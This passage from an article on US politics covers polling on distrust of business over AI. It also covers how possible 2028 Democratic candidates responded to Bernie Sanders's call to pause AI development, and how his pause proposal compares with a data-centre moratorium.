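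None of these results concerns a financial crash, so they can't show whether voters fear one more than losing their jobs or losing control of AI. But they suggest that a candidate who talks only about jobs, or only about extinction, will miss much of what worries people. Distrust of business could support either case for regulation. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

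Possible presidential candidates have still been cautious. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026), reporters asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced a halt, only one answered directly and about half did not reply. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna supported pausing data centres to varying degrees, while others talked about electricity bills, but Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology.

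Axios published those answers on August 23, before the midterms and the autumn's warnings about extinction, so some candidates may have changed their minds since. Almost none of them criticised Sanders, so their silence wasn't opposition. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's newly elected senator, has backed similar proposals.

Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting when he asked, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He wanted a plan for the country's energy needs, but the question also applies to safety and jobs. Sanders and Casar's announcement addresses safety, because the pause would last until a regulator had written the rules. It sets no comparable condition for workers, whereas the data centre moratorium would require Congress to act on job displacement before building could resume.
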